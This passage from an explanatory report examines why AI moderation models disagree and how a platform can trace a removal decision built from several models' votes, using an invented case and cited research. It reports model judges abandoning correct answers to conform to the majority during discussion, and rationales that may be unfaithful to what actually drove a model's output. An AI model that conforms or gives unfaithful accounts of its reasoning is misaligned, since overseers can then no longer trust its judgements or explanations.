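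The next possible cause is the cut-off. If B's score for "yes" were 0.45 and its cut-off 0.5, the two models might differ only in strictness. But suppose B's score averages 0.05 instead. A cut-off low enough to turn that into a "yes" would flag a great many harmless comments, so a different cut-off is a poor explanation for this disagreement.

One model can also be stricter than another without having a number the platform could adjust. *Judging the Judges* (2026) examined cases where models disagreed when grading answers against explicit criteria. One criterion required a clear statement that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The answer concluded that overriding the refusal could be justified, but GPT-4o-mini still rated it 4.99. The paper attributes such disagreements to how strictly each model applies the criteria, since the criteria were clear.

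A generous rating for a direct contradiction might also be a mistake. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence that the judges differ in strictness, because random mistakes would go both ways. In one comparison, the other judge rated 99.61% of the disputed answers higher than DeepSeek-V3.1 did.

### Different readings of the rule

The invented rule doesn't define what it means to deny a group's humanity. The platform adds a definition to both prompts, under which a comment does this if it describes the group's members as animals, disease, filth or objects, whether or not the writer means it literally. It then runs each model another 20 times. Model A again answers yes all 20 times, and model B now answers yes 17 times.

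A run of A and a run of B now differ 15% of the time, down from 95%, so most of the disagreement came from the definition. With only 20 runs, B's true rate of "no" could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The platform would need more runs to tell whether a second cause is worth looking for.

Three checks would make this result more convincing:

- Adding any text to a prompt can change a label. The platform should also try a definition of similar length that has nothing to do with the dispute, such as one of "protected group". If B goes back to answering no, the content of the first definition made the difference.
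- The platform should try a narrow definition, under which a comment denies humanity only if it literally states that the group's members aren't human. If A now answers no, both models are following the definition. If A still answers yes, it may not have been using the definition at all.
- The broad definition mentions disease, so it comes close to dictating the answer for this comment. The platform should test it on other disputed comments that the definition's examples don't match so neatly.

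The platform should also repeat the test for chance with the new prompt. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found that models generally gave consistent answers across three runs but tended to be less consistent when the definition contained exceptions.

If all these checks succeed, they show that the definition was enough to change B's answer. They don't reveal B's internal process, so they can't establish that B had been applying a narrower definition before, or any definition. B might have reacted to the everyday tone of a complaint about neighbours, and the explicit instruction might then have outweighed that reaction. In the same way, aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. The platform can report that B usually agrees with A when both have this definition, but it has no grounds for reporting that B "understood the term more narrowly".

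*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studied differences in interpretation on a larger scale. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, and asked five open models whether chatbot responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

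They also tested how each model interprets a rule by default. Each model judged the responses once without guidance, once with an instruction to read the rule narrowly, by its words, and once with an instruction to read it broadly, by its purpose. Where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite answers, the researchers checked which one matched the answer without guidance. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but how strongly depended on the model and the rule. The invented platform could run the same check on condition 2. If A's ordinary answer matched its broad reading and B's matched its narrow one, that would be evidence that they interpret the rule differently by default.

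Giving models the same instruction about how to interpret a rule can reduce disagreement without changing the rule. He and colleagues tested 12 such instructions, adapted from theories and principles that courts use to interpret statutes, on the five rules with the most disagreement. For all five, the models disagreed most, or nearly the most, when they were given no instruction. But many of the instructions reduced disagreement on some rules, while only a few did on others, so the platform would have to test an instruction on its own rule.

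The researchers also tried rewriting rules. One model judged each response under all 12 instructions, standing in for 12 different interpreters, while a second model edited the rule to bring the answers closer together. They measured disagreement by entropy, where P(y) is the share of interpreters who give answer y:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if two answers get half the votes each. For the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity", the average D fell from 0.413, about the value for an 11-to-1 split, to 0.033 after the rule was rewritten to require a response to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity".

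Revising a rule to produce more agreement may also change its meaning. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision requires only that they "not promote or condone" it. A response that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the revision but arguably not the original. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements may still miss what the rule's writers intended. The same problem arises on the invented platform, where the broad definition settles the dispute in A's favour. If B's reading was the intended one, the platform's models will agree on the wrong answer.

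Sometimes two rules conflict, and no definition can help. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used three frontier models to check whether responses complied with OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. The three agreed only moderately. Some of their disagreements arose because they interpreted the wording differently, which clearer definitions or more examples might fix. But the paper also found direct conflicts between principles in scenarios where OpenAI's models had responded very differently from one another. When principles conflict, somebody has to decide which takes priority.

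### Different readings of the facts

Model B's rationale also includes the claim that the commenter wanted an empty building. This is a reading of the facts, which a definition of denying humanity doesn't address. Since a comment meets condition 2 if it either denies humanity or calls for harm, A and B could now both answer yes to that condition and still disagree about "clear them out".

To test this, the platform can go back to the original rule and add the sentence "The writer wants the worshippers driven out of the town by force" to the prompt. A second version instead adds "The writer wants the congregation to move to another building." If both models answer yes to the first version and no to the second, they probably apply the rule the same way once the prompt states what the writer wants. If B still answers no to the first, its reading of "clear them out" can't be the whole explanation.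 The platform can also leave out the rule and ask each model what the writer wants to happen.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a case in which graders agreed on the facts but gave different grades. Three human examiners and three language models graded an answer from the Thai bar exam, and all six recognised which citation the candidate had left out. One examiner graded the answer strictly, two placed it in an upper band, and the models placed it in a middle band. The same split appeared on all three disputed grades for that question. The grading regulations didn't cover this kind of answer, so the paper locates the problem in the rubric, which stating the facts more clearly wouldn't have fixed.

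A disagreement about facts is harder to trace when a case includes several pieces of evidence that conflict. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, developed a method called CLUE for a related problem, explaining why a single model is unsure. The model gets a claim and two passages of evidence, and has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE then works in three steps:

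1. It calculates the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities for the three verdicts.
2. It finds pairs of phrases, such as one from each passage, that the model's attention connects strongly. (Attention is the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens.) A language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. It puts the three most important pairs into a prompt, and the original model writes its verdict and an explanation of its uncertainty. In a second version of CLUE, the program also steers the model's attention towards those phrases.

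An explanation from CLUE can identify the two statements that conflict, which is more useful to a fact-checker than "I am 73% confident".

To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the input. A faithful explanation should mention an inserted word more often when that word changes the model's uncertainty more. With ordinary prompting, the correlation between mentions and changes in uncertainty was slightly negative for all three main models on both datasets, from −0.13 to −0.03. With CLUE it was slightly positive, from 0.005 to 0.102. The improvement is consistent, but even CLUE's explanations reflect the model's uncertainty only weakly.

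The human evaluation is also weaker evidence for CLUE than it first appears. Twelve participants ranked three explanations for each claim, one from ordinary prompting and one from each of CLUE's two versions. They ranked one of CLUE's explanations first for overall quality 68% of the time. Random ranking would have produced 67%, since CLUE supplied two of the three. CLUE did somewhat better on helpfulness, at 73%, and on avoiding redundancy, at 76%.

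CLUE needs access to a model's attention and probabilities, and it doesn't compare models, but a platform can borrow its idea of looking for conflicting evidence. Suppose the invented prompt also includes the commenter's recent posts. In one, the commenter campaigns to turn the temple's building into a library. In another, the commenter calls the temple's members vermin. The library post supports B's reading, and the vermin post supports A's. The platform can delete one post at a time and run both models again. If deleting the library post changes B's answer to yes, while A answers yes every time, the models probably gave different weight to the same conflicting evidence.

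### Reliance on an irrelevant cue

If definitions and facts don't account for the disagreement, the platform should check whether details irrelevant to the rule affected the models' answers. The invented rule protects all religions equally, so replacing "temple" with "church" or "mosque" shouldn't matter. If B answered no for the temple but yes for the church, while A answered yes for both, the word "temple" would explain the disagreement. Neither rationale would have revealed this. The platform has to choose the replacement carefully, though, because changing "temple" to "chess club" would correctly change the answer to condition 1.

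Some models are much more sensitive to such changes than others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four models on sentence templates in which only the name of the group changed, across seven protected classes. For hateful templates, the label flipped in 10.5% of cases for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for a DeepSeek model, 2.2% for a GLM model and 0.9% for a MiniMax model. Yet all four had scored about the same on a conventional test, with balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful texts and on harmless ones) between 0.953 and 0.966. Two models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore disagree about a comment because one is much more sensitive to the group's name.

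The cue may also be in the platform's own instructions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reversed the numbers on a grading scale and left the descriptions of each level unchanged. The researchers converted the scores back, compared them with the originals, and subtracted the disagreement each judge showed between two identical passes. A clear effect of the numbering remained in 25 combinations of judge and task. If the invented platform used scores from 1 to 5, it could reverse the scale for both models and see whether the gap between their scores changed.

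A negative result applies only to the details that the platform changed. If B keeps answering no for the temple, the church and the mosque, it may still be reacting to the street name or the local news story.

### When the labels agree but the grounds differ

Suppose the shared definition leads both models to return "remove". That settles what to do with this comment, but A and B may still base the label on different grounds and give different labels again on the next comment.

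*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models' labels match people's. The study used 500 moral cases from an existing benchmark, 100 from each of five areas, and three people judged each case. Three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of labels.

In some areas, people and models also chose reasons for their judgments from a fixed list. For example, when they judged an everyday action wrong, they could select one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of principles in both by the number in at least one. If a person chose avoiding harm and telling the truth, and a model chose avoiding harm and respect, they would share one of three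 principles, an overlap of 1/3.

| Comparison | Overlap on everyday actions | Overlap on excuses for not doing a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models with each other | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Human annotators with each other | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Human annotators with models | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The bottom row also includes four smaller open models. People often chose different principles from each other, so the gap between 0.35 and 0.42 is modest. The high overlap among the frontier models is more striking, and may partly come from similar training, which would give them similar habits of justification. So two models that cite the same principle don't necessarily reach their labels the same way.

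In one case, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth gives the excuse "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected it, but two of the people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all the cases about excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, whereas the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

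The theft may not be why the models rejected the excuse. In another case, someone asked about walking the dog soon answers "No because I walked him yesterday", which is just as irrelevant but innocent. Several models rejected that excuse too, and still classified it as morally wrong. The classification may be partly a habit that has little to do with how the models reach the label. Machidon and colleagues stress that they compared stated grounds, which are no evidence of what caused a model's output. They also note that their five annotators had broadly similar Central European backgrounds, and that they used only one style of prompt.

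In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) found a similar gap using attributions, which are based on the models' behaviour rather than their stated reasons. The study used conventional classifiers for tabular data, not language models. On each of 24 datasets, Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based classifiers, which sort cases through a series of splits, and one logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. For cases where all five made the same prediction, Thackshanaramana ranked the features by importance using Shapley values and compared the rankings for each pair of models.

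This produced 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of them, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and a logistic regression. A major reason for the difference is that a logistic regression can't represent interactions, such as experience counting for more when someone also has a degree. For some criminal defendants, both kinds of model predicted a high risk of reoffending, but the main factor was prior convictions in one model's attributions and age in the other's.

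The paper attributes the whole difference to the type of model, because two XGBoost models (a tree-based type) trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. This control is weaker than it looks because XGBoost makes no random choices with its default settings, so the two models were probably identical. Different tree-based algorithms agreed far less than perfectly.

The 35.4% is not an estimate for language models, most of which share a basic design and differ mainly in size and training. A smaller comparison in the same paper is somewhat closer to their situation because it used simple neural networks that were all of one type. Still, 34.4% of the pairs fell below 0.5, which the paper attributes to randomness in training. These networks read only a few columns of numbers, so they are very different from a model that reads a policy and a comment.

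### Describing the difference across many cases

The tests so far start from one disputed comment. If A and B disagree on thousands of comments, the platform needs some idea of the general pattern before it can choose what to test. *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) uses a language model to describe in words how two other models differ. The prompt contains a sample of cases with both models' outputs and an instruction to describe where the outputs match, where they diverge and which features matter.

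To test the description, Doda and colleagues give another language model new cases, one model's output and the description, and have it predict the other model's output. They then swap the roles of the two compared models and average the results. They report accuracy separately for cases where the two models agree and cases where they disagree, because a description could lead to good predictions for one group and poor predictions for the other.

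They tried this on pairs of simple classifiers with similar accuracy but different outputs on 20% to 25% of cases. These are the results for decision trees with Gemini 2.0 Flash writing the descriptions:

| Dataset and information given | Correct where the models disagree | Correct where the models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Blood donors, outputs only | 70% | 83% |
| Blood donors, outputs and tree structure | 75% | 94% |
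| Cars, outputs only | 58% | 71% |

For the blood donors, this gives an overall accuracy of about 80% without the tree structure and 90% with it. If two models give the same output on 75% to 80% of cases, a predictor that always copies the known output will be right equally often, so the 80% figure is no better than copying. For the cars, the overall accuracy of about 68% is worse than copying.

But copying gets every disagreement wrong, and those are the cases that need explaining. On the blood donors, the predictor forecast a disagreement in 70% of the cases where the models disagreed and only 17% of the cases where they agreed. These forecasts are useful, although each pair of models had only about 78 test cases. The method also did well when the difference had a single known source. After the researchers corrupted one feature in the training data of one logistic regression, predictions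 based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions were correct for 88% of the disagreements.

Doda and colleagues didn't try to compare language models, which would probably be harder. Their datasets had four to eight named features, so a description could refer to a range of ages or blood-sugar levels, but a comment has no fixed list of features. Describing the structure of the models helped most with decision trees, which a language model can read as rules. Adding the weights of a small neural network helped much less, and a platform comparing two closed language models would have no internal information to add. The description is also fluent text written by a language model, so it could be wrong in the same ways as a rationale.

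The invented platform could still use the method to generate ideas. It could show a language model several hundred comments with the answers from A and B, and ask it to describe how the answers differ. The platform could then test the description on comments it had held back, with copying as the baseline. If the description were that B is lenient towards insults common in everyday speech, the platform could replace "plague" with "pestilence" in the Mill Road comment and count how often B still answers no.

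## Tracing a final decision made from several models' outputs

The platform removed the invented Mill Road comment even though two of its three models had returned "keep". That outcome depended on the platform's aggregation rule, the procedure that turns several models' outputs into one decision, so knowing why models A and B disagree doesn't explain the removal. People choose this rule, usually when they set up the system, so it doesn't appear in any model's rationale.

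### Whose reasons are behind the result

The simplest aggregation rule is a majority vote on labels. The reasons in the winning models' outputs then explain the result, provided that those outputs share reasons. Here, models B and C both output "keep", but their reasons contradict each other on both conditions. A vote on labels would keep the comment by 2 to 1, but the platform couldn't cite a reason for keeping it that appears in most of the models' outputs.

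A platform can also average the models' scores and compare the average with a cut-off. Suppose three models give another invented comment scores of 0.98, 0.40 and 0.30 for "remove". The average is 0.56, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the platform removes the comment, even though two of the three scores are below the cut-off. Using the median (the middle score), 0.40, would have kept the comment up. The 0.98 score decided this case, so that model's rationale is the closest thing to a reason for the removal. If the scores were 0.55, 0.52 and 0.49, no single score would decide the result, and a full explanation would have to show how the three scores were averaged and compared with the cut-off.

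Averaging also assumes that scores mean the same thing across models, and Fasching and Lelkes's comparison of moderation systems gives good reason to doubt that. *RoPoLL* (2026) points out that the panel method it builds on uses the plain average without justifying it or considering how it could fail.

Another option is to give all the outputs to a further model to decide. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon in which several models, the jurors, look for errors in another model's written reasoning. In one mode, a final model receives the original material and every juror's findings, with instructions to verify and merge the findings and fill in gaps. The final model can adopt a finding that only a minority of jurors made, or add one that no juror made. The stated reasons for the result are then its own, and they may be as unfaithful as any other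 model's.

The models can also discuss the case to try to reach agreement. In the discussion mode of *Reasoning Jury*, a language model moderator chooses the next speaker and keeps track of unresolved points. It ends the discussion when all the models agree, when a full round brings nothing new or when the arguments start repeating. The moderator sees only the conversation, because Wang and colleagues worried that access to the original material would make it a hidden extra juror, able to suppress a dissenting view by never calling on the model that held it. They didn't test whether this precaution works.

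The transcript of such a discussion can make reasons look more widely shared than they were. This system counts a finding as agreed if a majority endorsed it, or if one juror raised it and nobody objected, so an agreed finding may rest on one juror's reasons.

### Why the invented platform removed the comment

The invented platform holds a separate vote on each condition of its rule and removes a comment if both conditions get a majority.

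| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Remove |
| Model B | Yes | No | Keep |
| Model C | No | Yes | Keep |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Keep |

Models A and B answered yes to condition 1, and models A and C answered yes to condition 2. Each condition passed 2 to 1, so the platform removed the comment, although only model A had concluded that it should be removed. If the platform had counted each model's overall label instead, it would have kept the comment up.

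A group can reach different decisions depending on whether it counts its members' verdicts or their votes on the points behind those verdicts. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, credit its discovery to the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager and illustrate it with a court of three judges. A defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. The defendant is cleared by 2 to 1 if the court counts verdicts, but is liable if it counts votes on each point, since both points have a 2 to 1 majority.

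Their second example is more extreme. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so a majority vote on each one would approve it. In the same way, a platform whose rule had three conditions could remove a comment that all of its models would have kept.

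List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure must work for any combination of rational individual judgements, give every member equal weight, and settle every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition. Such a procedure cannot guarantee that the group's judgements will be complete, consistent and closed under logic (meaning the group accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted). Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls this the first of a long list of impossibility theorems. The invented platform can override the majority on the label, as it did, override the majority on one of the conditions, or accept answers that contradict each other.

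An example can help in choosing between counting conditions and counting labels. Suppose there are two conditions, and each of three models answers each condition correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. At least two of the three models get a given condition right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, so the majority is right on both conditions with probability 0.896² ≈ 0.80. A single model gets both conditions right with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so the probability that at least two of the three models each get both right is about 0.70.

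| Comment | Chance of removal, votes on conditions | Chance of removal, votes on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both conditions | 80% | 70% |
| Meets only one condition | 9% | 7% |

Counting conditions catches more comments that break the rule, but it also removes more that don't. It removes every comment that a vote on labels would remove, because a majority for "remove" implies a majority for each condition. For a rule that needs only one of its conditions to hold, the vote on labels removes every comment that counting conditions would. So the platform made its moderation stricter by choosing to count conditions, even if the people who set it up thought of that choice as a technical detail.

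Adding up the answers is also questionable for the Mill Road comment. Condition 2 is met if the comment denies the humanity of the group in condition 1. Model C answered yes to condition 2 but took the target to be a crowd of neighbours, so its answer is poor evidence that the comment dehumanizes a religious group. The platform combined that answer with model B's identification of a different target.

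The result can even depend on how finely the platform divides its rule. Condition 2 has two parts, denying humanity and calling for harm. Suppose model A had answered yes only because of the comparison with a disease, and model C only because of "Clear them out". If the models voted on each part separately, each part would get one yes out of three, so condition 2 would fail and the comment would stay up.

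Someone who reads only a summary written after the removal may never learn any of this. Suppose the platform gives the three rationales to a language model and asks it to explain the removal in one sentence. The model might return "The comment targets a religious congregation and likens people to a disease." Model B's rationale supports the first half and model C's supports the second, so the whole sentence has a source. It also reads almost exactly like model A's rationale. A reader would naturally assume that the models had agreed to remove the comment, but models B and C had both returned "keep". To be accurate, the summary would have to add that each condition got two votes out of three, that only one model answered yes to both, and that the platform counts the conditions separately.

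### How well panels decide

The usual argument for a panel is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and errs independently of the others, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. Nine independent voters who are each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

Language models tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on three benchmarks about inferences between sentences, with 100 human labels for every item. As its title indicates, the nine judges were worth about two independent ones. A common formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth, where ρ is the correlation between any two voters' errors, is:

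effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this formula, nine votes with a correlation of about 0.44 are equivalent to two independent votes. Adding more voters with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2.3.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) uses the term "confabulation consensus" for several models converging on the same wrong rationale. Its system, AgentAuditor, breaks each model's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps to form a tree that branches wherever the models' reasoning differs. Another model then compares the evidence at each branch without re-solving the whole problem.

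Across four ways of organising the models and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor was about 3 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. On average, asking a model to judge the answers in the ordinary way was no more accurate than voting. When the majority vote was wrong but at least one model was right, AgentAuditor recovered the right answer 65% of the time on a set of school maths problems. The models were small and old, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical, where a step is either valid or not. Moderation has fewer steps that can be checked this way, but the idea of locating the point where the models diverge still applies. In the Mill Road case, the models disagree on the two conditions, and a reviewer could start there.

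Voting can also make a panel look more certain than the evidence allows. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave judges claims with conflicting evidence and let them answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. On one dataset, a single judge returned a definite verdict 84.0% of the time, and a majority of three did so 88.7%. In 71% of the cases, all three judges had returned a definite verdict, so the vote mostly reproduced a bias they shared. Voting had no such effect on a second dataset. Adding a fourth answer, "conflicting", helped far more than changing the number of voters. A moderation platform could similarly let its models answer "unclear" and send those comments to a person.

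In August 2026, Wang and colleagues found that voting can fail for a reason largely unrelated to shared errors. Their jurors searched 200 long solutions to competition maths problems for wrong steps, which people had already marked. A majority vote counted a step as wrong only if most jurors had flagged that exact step, and they rarely did. If three jurors each have an independent 40% chance of finding a given error, there is only a 35% chance that at least two find it, but a 78% chance that at least one does.

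In the experiment, majority voting found 38% to 63% of the wrong steps. It scored 9 to 26 points below discussion on a 100-point scale that combines the share of wrong steps found with the share of correct steps left alone. Pooling everything that any juror flagged captured most of the benefit and beat discussion in two of six panels, so most of the gain came from having several models check the steps. An insurance claim with forty statements to check resembles this task more than the Mill Road comment does, because every model judging the comment answers the same two questions.

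The benchmark scored only which steps the jury flagged, so these results don't show that the jury's explanations were correct. Some indirect evidence suggests that the explanations are useful. When a model retried problems where the jury had found errors, it got 76.2% right when given descriptions of the errors and 71.2% when given only their locations.

Discussion adds the risk that models give in to the majority. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues compared people and models as judges. Each judge chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, and chose again. Reading the debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2 also became significantly more accurate,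 but some other models became less accurate.

Some of the judges then discussed the question with each other. These are the shares of correct answers before and after that discussion:

| Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of people | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, free to disagree | 50.9% | 48.1% |
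| Seven judges drawn from several models, free to disagree | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The scores for people and models aren't comparable, because Carro and colleagues instructed about half of the model judges to hold a false belief about the topic. The changes within each group are more informative. Discussion didn't help the people, and a simple vote on their answers after the debate did at least as well, at 62.5%. Requiring three copies of one model to agree made their performance significantly worse.

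The models' answers during the discussions show why. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree, 53.8% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. In the three-copy panels that were free to disagree, minority judges abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. Panels of mixed models showed the opposite pattern. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reached a similar overall conclusion about older systems, that panels usually help and debates often hurt.

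Wang and colleagues got good results from discussion among three runs of a single model, which scored 82.3 together and about 69 at best alone. Discussion probably helped because of the kind of task they used. A juror that has missed an error can check it once another juror points to it, so discussion adds findings. When every judge has already picked one of two answers, as with the Mill Road comment, discussion can only move judges from one answer to the other, and more judges argue for the majority's answer. If the invented platform let its models discuss the comment until they agreed, it should at least store their labels from before the discussion, because the transcript alone might not show whether model C changed its label for a better reason or merely to agree with the others.

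### How the path gets lost

Suppose the invented commenter appeals three months after the removal. The platform may have stored the three labels and little else. Developers often edit prompts and cut-offs, and unless somebody saves each version, nobody can tell which wording the models received that day. A copy kept only on a supplier's service can also be lost. OpenAI gave customers until 30 November 2026 to move the reusable prompts stored on its platform into their own code, because it was closing that feature.

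A model used in a decision may also have been retired by the time someone appeals. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the company told developers on 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027. That is 60 days' notice, the minimum Anthropic promises for publicly released models. Requests to a retired model fail, so a platform that used Opus 4.5 to remove a comment on 20 January couldn't rerun that judgement through Anthropic for an appeal in February. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude services they run, so the model may be available there for longer. Anthropic has also committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again at some point, but people appealing a decision can't wait for that.

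OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires less, but may give only about two weeks for preview models. It scheduled GPT-5 and o3 for shutdown on 11 December 2026. When it shuts down a model, it also shuts down the customized versions built on it. Retirements affect researchers as well as platforms. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in most of Carro and colleagues' panel experiments, retired from Anthropic's own service on 15 June 2026, about four months before their paper came out.

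Only the output stored at the time shows what the platform acted on, because rerunning a model may return a different output even while the model is still available. Customers can no longer reduce the variation between runs by setting the temperature to zero on the newest Claude models. Anthropic removed the temperature setting for every model in the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026. If a rerun of model B returns "remove", either the stored label or the rerun could be the rare result.

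Providers of closed models may also return only a shortened version of the reasoning trace, or none, so the customer can't store the full trace. This matters more for investigating why a model answered as it did than for proving what the platform did.

Other software may act on the case before or after the models do. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes how the effects of these components build up along a chain of suppliers. In its example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's support chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier from an outside supplier labels the case a mental health crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on an ordinary moment of stress. Testing each component alone could easily miss this kind of error.

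Neumann and Singh argue that each party usually sees and controls only its own part of the chain, and that typically nobody can observe all of it. They offer no measurements. On the invented platform, the moderation team sees the prompt it wrote, but may not see an instruction that a hosting company adds, or a filter that blanks out an insult before the text reaches model B. An open model doesn't solve this, because the software around it can still be closed. Similarly, a human reviewer who reverses a removal without comment leaves no record of the reason.

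### A decision record, field by field

A decision record is the set of stored inputs, settings, outputs and human actions that lets someone reconstruct a decision. Neumann and Singh list two related ideas, decision provenance and reviewability, among promising research directions, but they don't specify a format. The fields below are based on the ways a decision can become untraceable. All the entries are invented.

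| Field | What to store | Entry for the Mill Road comment |
|---|---|---|
| Case | The exact text and context sent to the models, with the time | The comment and the headline of the news story, with no account data; 14 September 2026, 09:12 |
| Rule | The wording in force, with a version number | Version 7, with two conditions and no definition of "denies humanity" |
| Prompt | The full text, including system prompt and permitted answers | Prompt 12, with "yes" or "no" to each condition, then a label and a rationale |
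| Models | Provider, host, exact version and settings for each | Dated versions of models A, B and C, with default settings |
| Outputs | Everything each model returned, including scores, traces, refusals and failed calls | A: yes, yes, remove. B: yes, no, keep. C: no, yes, keep. Three rationales; no trace from B's provider |
| Cut-offs | How scores became answers | A score of at least 0.5 counts as "yes" |
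| Aggregation rule | The procedure, who approved it, and what happens if a model fails | A majority on each condition, remove if both pass, refer failed calls to a person; approved by the head of moderation on 3 March 2026 |
| Tally | Votes on every condition and on the label | Condition 1: yes, 2 to 1. Condition 2: yes, 2 to 1. Labels: keep, 2 to 1 |
| Other components | Filters, routing and anything else that changed the text or its path | Spam filter passed the comment unchanged |
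| Human actions | Who did what and when, what they could see, and their reason | None before the removal |
| Outcome | The action taken and the exact notice sent | Removed at 09:13; copy of the notice |

How the votes are counted matters most for this comment. With three models and two conditions, counting votes on each condition and counting the models' final labels give different results only when one model answers yes to both conditions and the other two each reject one condition, but not the same one. A program can check for this pattern and send the comment to a person before the platform acts.

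If the models discuss a case, the record also needs each model's answers from before the discussion, the transcript, the moderator's exact version and the reason the discussion ended. *Reasoning Jury* already produces some of this, including dissenting views and the reason for stopping. It also sets the majority threshold according to how many jurors returned a usable result. A record should show that number, since a majority of five jurors differs from a majority of three. It should also document the moderator or final model as fully as any juror. Wang and colleagues kept the jurors fixed on two panels of open models and changed only the final model that merged their findings, which moved the score by about 6 points. Changing the moderator of a discussion moved it by 2.6 to 3.7 points.

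With the invented record, an auditor can prove what the platform did. The auditor can see that the three models received the same text and rule, check that each label follows from the model's own answers, and redo the vote by hand. These checks don't require running a model again, so they still work after every model has been retired. The auditor can also compare the tally with the notice sent to the commenter and see whether the notice left out the two "keep" labels.

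An auditor can't establish from the record why model A answered yes to condition 2. The record includes model A's rationale, but storing a rationale accurately doesn't make it faithful. The auditor would need to test its faithfulness, and most such tests require a model that still runs. If the platform expects a decision to matter later, it should run the tests while the model is available, for example by deleting "Clear them out", rerunning the model, and storing the new output with the old one. The record also shows that somebody approved counting conditions on 3 March, but not whether that was a sensible choice.

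Tracing a decision from its record assumes that the record is genuine. A platform could write the record after receiving a complaint. To rule this out, it can compute a short digital fingerprint of each record when it makes the decision and give the fingerprint to an outside party. If the record is changed later, its fingerprint will no longer match the one the outside party holds. This doesn't prevent the platform from recording false entries at the time of the decision. Detecting those would require comparing the record with the model providers' logs.

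### What the record costs

A good decision record contains a lot of personal data. The Mill Road record preserves a hostile remark about a religious congregation after the platform has taken it down, links it to an account, and may name the employee who handled the appeal. If the prompt had included the commenter's recent posts, the record would contain those too, most of them irrelevant. A breach would expose all of it. The record has to include whatever the models received, so the easiest protection is to leave unnecessary data out of the prompt.

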